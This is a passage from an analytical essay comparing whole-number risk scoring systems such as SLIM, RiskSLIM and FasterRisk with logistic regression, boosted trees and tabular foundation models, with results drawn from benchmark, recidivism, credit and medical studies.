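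The formula also shows why it helps to multiply before rounding. Multiplying the coefficients by m means dividing the feature values by m, which makes each xᵢⱼ smaller. For the same six coefficients, ignoring the constant, the worst case is that everyone has all six features and every lᵢ is 1. Direct rounding could then raise the average loss by up to 1.03, but multiplying by 3.45 first lowers this limit to 0.25. Giving everyone a risk of 50% produces an average loss of 0.69, so a limit of 1.03 is too high to be useful, and even 0.25 is far from tight.

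In tests on nine datasets, FasterRisk took less than five minutes and had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM in almost all cases, even when RiskSLIM had an hour to run. On loan data with 1,917 yes-or-no features, RiskSLIM could not finish within 15 minutes if a card had more than one feature. When Liu and colleagues switched off each part of FasterRisk in turn, fixing m at 1 did particular harm on most of the datasets, including those on income, mammograms and loans. Some of what RiskSLIM appeared to lose by using whole numbers therefore came from fixing the value of a point.

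On the income cards, RiskSLIM gives 3 points for being married, which multiplies the odds of earning over $50,000 by 20. FasterRisk gives 4 points, but each is worth less, and together they multiply the odds by about 12. RiskSLIM could not produce a multiplier between 7 and 20.

Liu and colleagues also print two cards that FasterRisk produced from the same mammogram data, for patients having a biopsy:

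| Feature | First card | Second card |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed (well-defined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Age 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| AUC on test data | 0.853 | 0.859 |

The difference in AUC means very little because the test data were only one fifth of 961 patients, but the choice of card matters for some patients. For a woman of 50 with an oval mass whose margin is neither well defined nor spiky, the first card gives −2 points and a 22.8% risk of cancer, while the second gives 1 point and a 34.6% risk.

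The first card's table also omits part of what the model predicts. It lists a risk of 71.4% for any total of 5 or more, but a patient aged 60 or over with an irregular, spiky mass scores 9, and her risk under the formula behind the table is about 89%.

### New targets in 2026

SLIM minimizes errors and RiskSLIM minimizes logistic loss, but users may care more about how well a score ranks people. Shiina, Ikeda and Takano (2026), in *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization*, fit points to improve that ranking directly. AUC, which measures the ranking, is hard to maximize because it jumps as the points change, so they use a substitute, the buffered AUC, which is never higher than an AUC with no credit for ties. Their method compares every person who had the outcome with every person who did not. The penalty for a pair is 0 if the person with the outcome scores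 at least one point higher, 1 if the two tie, and one more for every point by which the person with the outcome is behind. The buffered AUC is 1 minus the average penalty, provided that a lead of one point is the best margin to require.

The invented risk score in the first section, for example, has an AUC of 0.84 with half credit for ties and 0.76 with none. Its buffered AUC is 0.65, because that measure counts ties as full errors and penalizes large mistakes even more. The method may therefore favor cards that spread people over more totals, even when a simpler card has nearly the same ordinary AUC. Comparing all pairs also takes a lot of computation, and the apnea data, with 1,922 patients, would require more than 650,000 comparisons.

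Shiina and colleagues limit the number of questions instead of the number of coefficients. Four age bands count as one question, since a user has to find out a person's age only once. Counting questions is a better measure of the work of filling in a card. They report that their scores often had higher AUCs than scores built with penalized or stepwise regression, and took at most a few minutes to fit.

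Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, argue that a score should be judged by the decisions it leads to. If a doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least p, the net benefit is

true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

A doctor who treats patients with a risk of 20% or more accepts up to four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive. In the invented example, treating everyone who scores 2 or more gives 30 true and 30 false positives among 200 people. The net benefit is 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.25, or about 0.11. Treating all 200 would have a net benefit of zero.

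Chi and Birbil's method maximizes a weighted average of net benefit over several values of p, minus a penalty for each feature. If p = 50% is the only value, false positives and missed cases count equally, and the method is essentially SLIM. With several values, it finds a separate cut-off for each, so its risk table does not have to follow a logistic curve. They tested it on eight public datasets and a large credit dataset, and describe its performance as competitive with or better than SLIM, RiskSLIM, logistic regression and the lasso. The method is most useful if people can agree in advance which values of p matter, because the fitted points depend on that choice.

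*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) builds scores from boosted trees that each test one condition, such as whether a patient is 70 or over. No tree combines two features, so the sum of the trees is still additive. The software merges trees that test the same condition and prints the results as a table of points. The paper compares it with AutoScore, which divides measurements into bands and converts regression coefficients into points. The next table gives the average AUC over 50 random splits of each dataset.

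| Dataset | Logistic regression | AutoScore | Boosted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank (health records) | 0.745 | 0.720 | 0.743 |
| Cardio | 0.782 | 0.784 | 0.786 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.801 | 0.817 |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 0.789 | 0.764 | 0.776 |

The boosted scores beat AutoScore by 0.002 to 0.023 and used an average of 17 rules (each a single cut-off on one feature) instead of 41. Georgantas and Richiardi call all four gains statistically significant, but the 50 splits reuse the same people, so ordinary tests tend to overstate the certainty. Compared with logistic regression, the boosted scores ranged from 0.013 worse to 0.004 better, so replacing smooth effects with a few steps lost little accuracy on these datasets. However, a card with 17 rules is much longer than the five-line ones above. The points in their printed example, a score for heart failure, are also decimals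 such as 0.9 and 1.6. A clinic that wanted whole numbers could multiply them by 10, but a patient aged 70 or over would then get 16 points for age alone.

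## Tests against support vector machines, forests and boosted trees on public datasets

The models in the previous section all add up contributions from their features, so measuring how much accuracy this restriction loses requires testing scoring systems and black boxes on the same data. SLIM's developers did this in 2013 and 2016, and both times concluded that their scores were about as accurate as the alternatives. Most of their results support this, but SLIM's largest advantage over a black box probably arose because the black box was badly configured.

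### Seven datasets in 2013

Ustun and colleagues published their first results in 2013 and a fuller version, covering six of the seven datasets, in April 2014. They used five-fold cross-validation and let the software search for up to an hour for each score. The table gives test errors in percent. The violent-crime row comes from the 2013 version and the other rows from the 2014 version. "Best decimal model" means the most accurate of four linear models with decimal coefficients: plain logistic regression, the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net.

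| Outcome predicted | Cases | SLIM | Best decimal model | Kernel SVM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (biopsy) | 683 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Five-year survival after breast cancer surgery | 306 | 23.2 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| Web image is an advertisement | 2,359 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Breast cancer (mammogram) | 961 | 20.1 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 20.2 |
| Spam email | 4,601 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
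| First player won at tic-tac-toe | 958 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Violent crime (foster-care data) | 558 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 or more |

In the 2013 results, SLIM's error minus the SVM's was +0.8, −3.0, −0.1, 0, +0.9, +2.6 and +0.6 percentage points, in the order of the table, with a mean of about 0.3. (In the later version, SLIM's error on mammograms was 0.9 points lower than the SVM's instead of equal to it, which lowers the mean to 0.1.) SLIM's error was on average about 0.7 points higher than that of the better of the SVM and the random forest on each dataset.

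These averages depend heavily on the surgery data, where SLIM's error was 3 points lower than the SVM's. That dataset has only 306 patients, and SLIM's error had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across the folds. The SVM's error was 26.2%, barely below the roughly 26.5% that would come from predicting the more common outcome for every patient. Without this dataset, SLIM's average disadvantage rises to 0.8 points against the SVM and 1.3 against the better black box.

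We can use the column for decimal models to split the 0.7-point gap between SLIM and the better black box into two parts. SLIM's error was about 0.4 points higher than the best decimal model's, which reflects SLIM's whole-number coefficients and shorter list of features. The best decimal model's error was about 0.3 points higher than the better black box's, which reflects its restriction to adding up the features' contributions. The split is approximate because picking the best of four linear models and the best of two black boxes after seeing the results understates both groups' error.

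The accuracy gap between SLIM and the black-box classifiers varies a great deal from one dataset to another. On spam, the random forest beat SLIM by 2.6 points and the best decimal model by 2.3, so most of the gap came from limiting the model to a sum. On the advertisements, the better black box beat SLIM by 1.1 points, but the best decimal model closed almost all of that gap.

The lasso, a linear model, classified 98.3% of finished tic-tac-toe games correctly, even though a win depends on three squares together and Ustun and colleagues included the dataset as a nonlinear problem. SLIM did worse with almost as many coefficients as the lasso (18 against 19), so sparsity can't explain the difference. The restriction to whole-number points may be responsible, or the search may not have found the best scoring system within the hour allowed. The difference could also be chance, since SLIM's error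 had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points across folds.

SLIM's scores were usually much shorter than the other linear models. On the advertisement data, which have more than 1,400 features, SLIM used 14 coefficients and logistic regression without a penalty used 616. Logistic regression overfit, with errors on 0.5% of the training images and 8.5% of the test images, while SLIM's errors were 2.8% in training and 3.6% in testing. But logistic regression without a penalty is a weak baseline when there are so many features. The lasso used 118 coefficients and had an error of 2.7%.

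Ustun and colleagues wrote that SLIM dominated the lasso on five of the six datasets in the longer version, even when they considered every strength of the lasso's penalty. This appears to conflict with their own table of results, in which the lasso had the lower test error on every dataset except the surgery data. SLIM's advantage was that it needed fewer features to reach a given accuracy, except on tic-tac-toe.

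### Two coefficients for breast cancer

The 2016 test, by Ustun and Rudin, used ten-fold cross-validation on eight public datasets of 250 to 32,561 cases. Four of these datasets were also in the 2013 comparison, so the two tests are not independent. The only black box in the 2016 test was a kernel SVM, so it did not cover random forests, and neither test included boosted trees.

The next table gives the results for four of the datasets. Each cell shows the test error and then, for the linear models, the number of coefficients.

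| Outcome predicted | SLIM | Lasso | Ridge regression | Kernel SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (biopsy) | 3.4% (2) | 3.4% (9) | 3.4% (9) | 3.5% |
| Bankruptcy | 0.8% (3) | 0.0% (3) | 0.4% (6) | 0.4% |
| Poisonous mushroom | 0.0% (7) | 0.0% (21) | 1.7% (113) | 0.0% |
| Spam email | 6.3% (34) | 10.0% (28) | 26.3% (57) | 13.7% |

The breast cancer score is the strongest evidence for SLIM. With two coefficients, it was about as accurate as linear models with nine. The best method in the test, a linear SVM, had an error of 3.1%, or about 21 mistakes among 683 patients, compared with SLIM's 23. The kernel SVM's error was 0.3% in training and 3.5% in testing, so it fitted the training patients almost perfectly but predicted no better than SLIM for new ones. The other seven features add very little accuracy to the two in SLIM's score.

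Ustun and Rudin also fitted an even simpler model to these data, which predicts one class if at least five of eight yes-or-no questions are answered yes. Its error was 4.8%, or about ten more mistakes than the two-coefficient score. The additional features did not make up for weighting them all equally and reducing each rating to a single cut-off.

On the bankruptcy data, the difference between 0.8% and zero is two firms out of 250, which is too few to show which method is better. The mushroom data are also so easy to classify that they can't distinguish between the best methods.

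The lasso did better than SLIM mainly when both used many features, for example on the breast cancer, heart disease and mammogram data. Ustun and Rudin attribute this to SLIM's whole-number points. Their explanation fits the theorem discussed earlier, which allows smaller points when there are fewer features. A hospital that wants a five-line card should therefore lose little accuracy by using whole numbers, though decimals might do better on a card with thirty lines.

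### The trouble with the spam result

In the 2016 table, the scoring system SLIM had an error rate on spam 7.4 percentage points lower than a kernel SVM's, a difference of about 340 emails out of 4,601. In the earlier test, the SVM's error was 0.9 points lower than SLIM's. SLIM's error fell by only 1.1 points between the tests, with 34 coefficients instead of 18. The SVM's error rose from 6.5% to 13.7%, although both tests used the same kind of kernel and the same software package.

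In the earlier test, the SVM's error was 3.3% in training and 6.5% in testing. In 2016 these figures were 1.3% and 13.7%, a pattern typical of overfitting. Ustun and Rudin tried 25 values of the SVM's main penalty and reported the one with the lowest test error, so a poor choice among those values can't explain the higher test error. But, as in the apnea study, they list no search over γ, and too large a γ would explain the overfitting.

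Another possible cause is the scale of the features. Some features in the spam data are word frequencies, which are often below 1, and others measure runs of capital letters, which can be more than 40 letters long. If two emails differ by 0.2 in the frequency of a word and by 40 in their longest run of capitals, the word adds 0.04 to the squared distance between them and the capitals add 1,600. Unless the analyst rescales the features, word frequencies have almost no effect on the kernel SVM.

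The same problem would hurt ridge regression. A feature whose values are small numbers, such as a word frequency below 1, needs a large coefficient to have much effect, and ridge regression penalizes large coefficients. Its error on spam was 8.8% in the earlier test and 26.3% in 2016. Its training error in 2016 was 26.1%, so it fit even its training data poorly. Unscaled features would explain both failures, although this is a guess. Ustun and Rudin weighted the two types of error differently for some datasets, but not for spam.

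A black box can get an error below 13.7% on these emails. The earlier random forest had an error of 4.8%, 1.5 points lower than the best SLIM result from either test. A reader who saw only the 2016 table would conclude that the scoring system was far more accurate than a black box, when it was probably somewhat less accurate.

On any dataset, the published accuracy gap between two models depends on how well each was set up. The inventors of a method know how to get the best results from it and have less reason to spend time improving a rival. The same concern applies to papers that introduce new black boxes and include a scoring system or logistic regression only for comparison.

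In both SLIM tests, as in the apnea study, the researchers chose settings by their errors on the test folds. The more settings they try for a method, the better it looks. Suppose a method's true error is 20% at each of 25 settings, and the researchers measure each on 300 cases, with a standard error of 2.3 points. If the 25 measurements were independent, we would expect the lowest to be about 15.5%, or 4.5 points below the true error. In practice the bias is much smaller, because neighboring settings give nearly the same predictions.

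The 2016 tests used six settings for SLIM, 25 for the kernel SVM, 1,000 for the lasso and 19,000 for the elastic net, but only the defaults for the decision trees. The bias therefore favored most of SLIM's rivals, while the lack of tuning hurt the trees. These effects may not cancel out. A fairer procedure would choose the settings on one part of the data and measure the error on another.

Most of the datasets were also small, which favors simple models because they overfit less. We therefore can't infer from a one-point difference between SLIM and a forest on 961 mammograms how large the difference would be on a million.

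### Larger benchmarks of readable models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* doesn't promote a new method, which reduces the risk of bias. It compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 public datasets, 79 of which have a yes-or-no outcome. Seven of the methods apply to those 79: logistic regression, ordinary decision trees, optimized sparse trees, naive Bayes, nearest neighbors and two flexible additive models. The study includes no black box and no scoring system, so it can't measure the gap between them. It does help show whether an additive model gains much by replacing straight lines with curves.

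In logistic regression, ten extra years of age change the total by the same amount at 30 as at 70. An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) uses many small trees to let the effect of each feature follow any curve, and it can add terms for pairs of features. A person can read the model from one graph per feature but cannot easily compute a prediction by hand.

For numerical outcomes, such as prices, the curves made a large difference, with EBMs ranked first and linear models near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had only a slight lead and naive Bayes was clearly worst. The results for the other methods overlapped too much for the researchers to rank them. They suggest that yes-or-no predictions depend on where a model draws its boundary through overlapping groups, so models with very different internal structures can perform alike. This is encouraging for scoring systems, which are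 mostly used for yes-or-no outcomes, but the methods may still have differed in accuracy on individual datasets.

The researchers also tried to predict which method would win from properties of the data, such as the number of cases, the balance between the classes and how often similar cases had different outcomes. This worked for numerical outcomes but hardly at all for yes-or-no ones, where the only clear pattern they found was that logistic regression did relatively better when one feature separated the classes well. Someone deciding whether a simple model will be good enough therefore has to try it on the actual data.

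Sparse decision trees were much smaller than ordinary trees and only slightly less accurate, but took about 100 times as long to train. The extra training time doesn't affect the people the model is used on, and it hardly matters for a score that a hospital will use for years.

The benchmark also cites a comparison of interpretable models by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive ones. It describes their results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but notes that they left out other interpretable approaches. The best additive models fit a detailed curve for every feature, so the results support the additive form more than they support five-line scorecards.

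### Where logistic regression falls far behind

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, tested two black boxes, random forests and XGBoost (a popular program for boosted trees), alongside logistic regression and single decision trees on seven public datasets. They measured performance with the macro F1 score. For each class, F1 combines *precision* (the share of cases assigned to the class that belong there) with *recall* (the true positive rate for that class), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one, and a perfect score is 1.

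| Dataset | Type of outcome | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Yes or no | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.815 |
| Credit | Yes or no | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.716 |
| Spam email | Yes or no | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| Churn (customers who leave) | Yes or no | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.747 | 0.750 |
| Forest cover type | Several classes | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.942 |
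| Gesture phase | Several classes | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.596 | 0.638 |
| Car rating | Several classes | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.908 | 0.974 |

Logistic regression trailed XGBoost by 0.015 to 0.036 on income, credit and spam, and it beat the random forest on credit. On the last four datasets, it trailed XGBoost by 0.149 to 0.616.

The three largest gaps are on the datasets with more than two classes. Part of the reason is the measure, macro F1. If 90 of 100 cases belong to one class and five to each of two others, a model that puts every case in the largest class has an accuracy of 90% but a macro F1 of only 0.32, because it scores zero on both rare classes. So the gap between 0.358 and 0.974 on the car data doesn't mean that logistic regression made 62 more mistakes per 100 cars. These datasets are also not typical for scoring systems, which are mostly used to separate two groups.

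Churn has only two classes, so it is the more worrying example for supporters of scoring systems. A single decision tree scored 0.735 there, almost as high as XGBoost. The tree also came close to XGBoost on the car data, where it beat the random forest. A readable model could therefore capture what logistic regression missed in these cases, at least if the tree was small. Trees can use cut-offs and combinations of features, while logistic regression gives each numeric feature a single slope. For example, if customers in the middle of some range are the most likely to leave, a tree can represent that pattern with two cut-offs, but a single slope can't.

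A scoring system can also use cut-offs, as the apnea card does for body mass index, so it might have made up some of logistic regression's shortfall on the churn data. It could not have made up the part that depends on combinations of features unless someone added lines for them. On the gesture data, even a single tree performed far worse than the forest and XGBoost, which suggests that the pattern there needs a large model.

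How the analyst codes the categories may also matter. All the inputs in the car data are categories. If software numbers them in alphabetical order, "high" becomes 0, "low" becomes 1 and "medium" becomes 2, and logistic regression has to treat "low" as halfway between "high" and "medium". A tree can correct for this with an extra split. Giving each category its own yes-or-no feature would solve the problem. Elhadri and colleagues print rules for the income data that use such features, so the coding may have been sensible throughout, but a score of 0.358 on a dataset as small and orderly as the car data is low enough to make the coding worth checking.

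The paper mainly introduced XNNTab, a neural network that it calls fully interpretable. XNNTab scored higher than logistic regression on six of the seven datasets and matched it on credit. It combines learned features linearly, and each feature comes with a short rule that describes when it is active. But a prediction for the income data involves about 29 active features on average, and the rules are approximate; one covers only 56% of the cases that strongly activate its feature. A person therefore could not use the model the way a nurse uses a five-line card.

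### Models trained on millions of invented tables

Black-box models called *tabular foundation models* are now more accurate than random forests and boosted trees on many small and medium-sized tables, according to Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*. The first, TabPFN, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Its developers trained it on millions of synthetic datasets. An analyst gives it the labeled cases together with the new ones, and it returns predictions in a single pass, with no further training or tuning.

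The original TabPFN could handle about 1,000 cases, its second version 10,000, and TabPFN-2.5 handles 50,000. TabPFN-2.5 also matches complex combinations of models tuned for four hours. A related model, TabICL, accepts up to 500,000 cases. These models are complete black boxes, because each prediction passes through many layers of a network trained on data unrelated to the problem.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared the second versions of both models with older methods in 386 evaluations across four collections of classification datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent. CatBoost is another program for boosted trees, and a neural additive model (NAM) uses a small neural network to draw a curve for each feature, then adds up the results.

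| Method | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| TabPFNv2 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Random forest | 84.2 | 86.7 | 79.7 | 82.4 |
| XGBoost | 84.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| NAM | 82.7 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

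TabICLv2 beat CatBoost by 1.4 to 3.1 points, so studies that used forests or boosted trees as the best available black box understate the current gap between simple models and black boxes. Eisenberg and his co-authors trained every method on at most 1,600 cases, so TabICLv2's margin may be smaller on large datasets.

In the lower half of the table, logistic regression was about 6 points behind CatBoost on average, but the NAM, which also just adds up a separate contribution from each feature, was less than 2 points behind. EBMs were closer still, though they may use pairs of features. Most of logistic regression's deficit therefore came from using straight lines, or from how the analysts prepared its inputs, rather than from addition. A scoring system can recover much of the accuracy by approximating a curve with several cut-offs for the same feature, but each cut-off adds a line to the card.

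Some of these datasets have more than two classes, and the researchers ran the older methods with fixed settings, so the gap for logistic regression may be overstated for the same reasons as in the spam and car examples. Their own method, TICL³, fits one linear rule for everyone and a correction for each person, using similar past cases that TabICLv2 selects. It was 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2 and beat CatBoost in 266 of the 386 evaluations. On ten of the datasets, the shared rule was right 76.1% of the time on its own and 89.9% with the corrections.

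Eisenberg and colleagues call the method interpretable by design because the coefficients for each person add up exactly to that person's score. But the coefficients differ from person to person, and the foundation model influences them. As they acknowledge, a feature with a coefficient of zero may still have affected the prediction by changing which past cases the model selected. Applicants could not use one person's coefficients to check another person's result, as they could with a printed scorecard.

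Miftachov and colleagues replaced the last step of TabICL with a weighted average of past outcomes, much like the vote in a kernel SVM. On 55 datasets, this was about as accurate as existing foundation models. A doctor could see which past patients counted most toward a prediction, but not why the network rated them as similar to the current one, because it compares patients by long lists of numbers that it computes internally.

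None of these 2025 and 2026 benchmarks includes a scoring system with whole-number points, so we can only estimate the gap through logistic regression. On spam, SLIM's error in the earlier test was 0.1 points higher than plain logistic regression's, and logistic regression was 3.6 points behind XGBoost on macro F1 in the 2025 results. That would put SLIM's 18-coefficient score roughly 4 points behind boosted trees, and perhaps further behind a foundation model. The estimate mixes two measures and two ways of splitting the data, so it could easily be off by a couple of points.

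Anyone who develops a score on a few thousand cases can now compare it directly with TabICL or TabPFN in minutes, using the same training and test data. These models need no tuning, which reduces the risk of repeating the 2016 spam comparison, in which a poorly configured black box made the scoring system look better than it was.

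## Comparisons on court, credit and hospital records

Unlike the public benchmarks in the previous section, records from courts, lenders and hospitals often involve rare outcomes, and many of these institutions already use a score or a commercial product that any new model would have to beat. In several comparisons on these records, short scores came within about 0.01 to 0.03 of the AUC of larger models. The gap was wider in two cases, at 0.08 for predicting arrests for murder or manslaughter, which were very rare, and 0.066 on hospital wards, where the black box also used much more information than the simple score.

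### Nine methods on prisoners' records

*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) used records of 33,796 people released from prisons in 15 American states in 1994 to predict six kinds of arrest over the next three years. Each record was converted into 48 yes-or-no features, such as "aged 18 to 24 at release". The paper compared SLIM with the lasso, ridge regression, three methods that build trees or rules, random forests, boosted trees and a kernel SVM. SLIM could use at most eight features, with points from −10 to 10.

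The study avoids two faults of the earlier SLIM tests. The researchers set aside a third of the data for testing and chose every method's settings on the rest. They also tried seven values of γ for the kernel SVM, which made the test fairer to it than the spam comparison was. The table gives test AUCs for SLIM, one linear model and the three black boxes.

| Arrested for | Share of prisoners | SLIM | Ridge regression | Random forest | Kernel SVM | Boosted trees |
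|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offense | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Drug offense | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Fatal violence | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

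On the first five outcomes, SLIM's AUC averaged 0.01 below that of boosted trees and slightly above the kernel SVM's. Ridge regression, which only adds up its features, did as well as boosted trees on average. Restricting a model to addition therefore did not appear to reduce accuracy on these data, and SLIM's small shortfall must come from its limit of eight features and its whole-number points.

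Fatal violence is the exception, with SLIM's AUC 0.08 below that of boosted trees and 0.06 below that of ridge regression. The test data included only about 79 people arrested for murder or manslaughter, so each AUC could easily be off by 0.03 or more. Still, SLIM trails both models, and eight features could plausibly be too few to identify such a small group.

The AUCs in this study are unusual because each one summarizes 19 models. For each method and outcome, the researchers fitted 19 models, each with a different penalty for missing an arrest, and drew the ROC curve through the resulting pairs of true and false positive rates. SLIM's AUC of 0.72 therefore describes 19 different cards. A parole board that adopted one of them would be using a single point on the curve, and the AUC doesn't show how well that card's totals rank people.

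The procedure probably also understates the random forest's performance on rare outcomes. A forest that predicts "no" for everyone, whatever the penalty, gets an AUC of 0.5, even if the share of its trees that vote "yes" is higher for the people who are later arrested. Ranking prisoners by that share might have given a much higher AUC.

SLIM's card for arrest for any offense, described in the first section, had a true positive rate of 76.6% and a false positive rate of 44.5% in the test data. Among 1,000 released prisoners, 590 of whom would be arrested, it would correctly flag about 452 and wrongly flag about 182. A five-feature lasso model had a lower true positive rate (70.9%) and almost the same false positive rate (43.8%). A small decision tree had a slightly higher true positive rate (79.1%) but also a higher false positive rate (47.9%). Zeng and colleagues suggest that no model may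 be able to do much better.

Here is their card for drug offenses, which predicts an arrest if the total exceeds 7:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Prior arrest for a drug offense | 9 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 5 |
| Aged 25 to 29 at release | 3 |
| Prior arrests for more than one type of crime | 2 |
| Prior arrest for a property offense | 1 |
| Aged 30 to 39 at release | −1 |
| No prior arrests | −6 |

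The researchers summarize the card as predicting a drug arrest for anyone with a prior drug offense. Like the summary of the apnea card, this one leaves out a group. Someone aged 18 to 24 with no drug arrest, but with a property arrest and arrests for more than one type of crime, scores 8 and also gets a "yes".

We can use the frequencies in the paper to compare the card with the single question of whether a prisoner had a prior drug arrest. About 47% of the prisoners had one, and 32% of those were arrested for drugs again within three years. Flagging everyone with a prior drug arrest would therefore catch about 75% of future drug arrests, with a false positive rate of about 40%. The card catches 85.7%, with a false positive rate of 51.1%. For every 1,000 prisoners, the card's six other lines catch about 21 more of the 200 who are arrested for drugs, and wrongly flag about 89 more of the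 800 who are not.

Zeng and colleagues tested all nine methods on limited records, which had no employment history, almost no information on education, and valid entries on drug treatment for fewer than 14% of prisoners. Using yes-or-no features may also have reduced the performance of some black boxes. When the researchers added continuous measurements, most results barely changed, but the kernel SVM improved by 7.7% on fatal violence. Black boxes might therefore still benefit from fuller records, even though the methods performed almost equally on these 48 features.

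A later study, *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), used records from Broward County, Florida, and from Kentucky. Several interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as black boxes did, and better than COMPAS or the Arnold PSA, a simple score that some courts use before trial. On the Kentucky data, RiskSLIM produced the same card for several outcomes in all five rounds of cross-validation, although the training data in those rounds overlapped. With a dataset as large as Kentucky's, the choice of card may be less arbitrary than it seemed from the two different mammogram cards.

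### COMPAS against two facts

The best-known challenge to COMPAS is Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's 2018 paper, *The accuracy, fairness and limits of predicting recidivism*. COMPAS has 137 questions and scores each defendant from 1 to 10, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. Dressel and Farid predicted rearrest within two years in Broward County from age and number of previous convictions alone. Their logistic regression was right 66.8% of the time and COMPAS 65.4%. A kernel SVM with seven features did no better, at 65.2%.

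They also asked 400 people recruited online to make predictions from short descriptions of defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, a result that drew most of the criticism. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, objected that the descriptions contained only facts known to predict crime, and that participants learned after each answer whether they were right. A judge reads long files full of irrelevant detail and rarely learns what happened later. Holsinger and colleagues also pointed out that COMPAS was more accurate than the participants by a statistically significant margin.

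These objections do not affect the two-feature model. They also remark, more relevantly, that COMPAS collects many facts about people's changing circumstances but uses relatively few of them in its risk score, so comparing 137 questions with two exaggerates the difference in the models' size. COMPAS's maker, Equivant, welcomed the result. In a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), it said the study confirmed that COMPAS meets an "increasingly accepted" standard, an AUC of 0.70. But meeting that standard is a poor reason to buy COMPAS if a model using only two facts performs as well.

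In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and extended it to three more datasets. On the original data, COMPAS was right 65% of the time, and their logistic regression was right 68% of the time using the five facts shown to participants. For violent crime, both were right 89% of the time. Predicting "no" for everyone was equally accurate, because only 11% of the defendants were arrested for a violent crime.

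Two of the datasets came from another tool, the LSI-R, and included ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. Adding these to the regression hardly changed its accuracy but improved its ranking of people by risk. Very few people had a predicted risk above 50%, so the yes-or-no answer was nearly always "no" with or without the extra facts. In one of these datasets, 9% of people returned to prison. The regression with the extra facts placed 80% of those who returned in the riskier half of its ranking, compared with 74% for the LSI-R.

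So Dressel and Farid's measure could have missed some benefit from using more features. This is less likely in their own data, where 48% of defendants were rearrested and many predictions were close to the 50% cutoff. Their regression also had an advantage over COMPAS because they fitted it to Broward County records, whereas Equivant had developed COMPAS elsewhere. A court that wants better predictions might therefore gain more by fitting a simple model to its own records than by buying a complicated one.

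COMPAS is a black box mainly because it is secret, so a simple score that beats it might not match the best model a computer could learn. The comparisons with the kernel SVM and those by Zeng and colleagues are better evidence, and they also showed little or no advantage for black boxes.

### Home-equity loans

In 2018 FICO, formerly Fair Isaac, ran a public contest called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. The company released anonymized records of about 10,000 applicants for home-equity lines of credit. Contestants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain their predictions.

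*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* describes the model that Chen, Rudin and colleagues entered, which needed no separate explanation. It groups related features, such as those about late payments, into small subscores and combines these into an overall risk estimate. They reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. However, the model is much larger than a five-line scorecard, so the result is stronger evidence for transparent models in general than for very sparse ones.

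The HELOC results in the section on fitting points give a better idea of how much accuracy a shorter score loses on loans of this kind. The boosted score and AutoScore had AUCs 0.013 and 0.025 below logistic regression's, and on a different credit dataset logistic regression's macro F1 was only 0.015 below XGBoost's. From these gaps, we might expect a short credit score to perform 0.02 to 0.04 worse than a good black box, although the estimate combines different datasets and measures.

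None of these comparisons can show how rejected loan applicants would have behaved, also because lenders learn whether someone repays only if they lend to that person. A black box and a scorecard with equal accuracy on past borrowers could differ on the people a lender used to turn away. A strange prediction for such people would be easier to notice on a scorecard, but the lender still would not know whether it was wrong.

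### Deaths in intensive care

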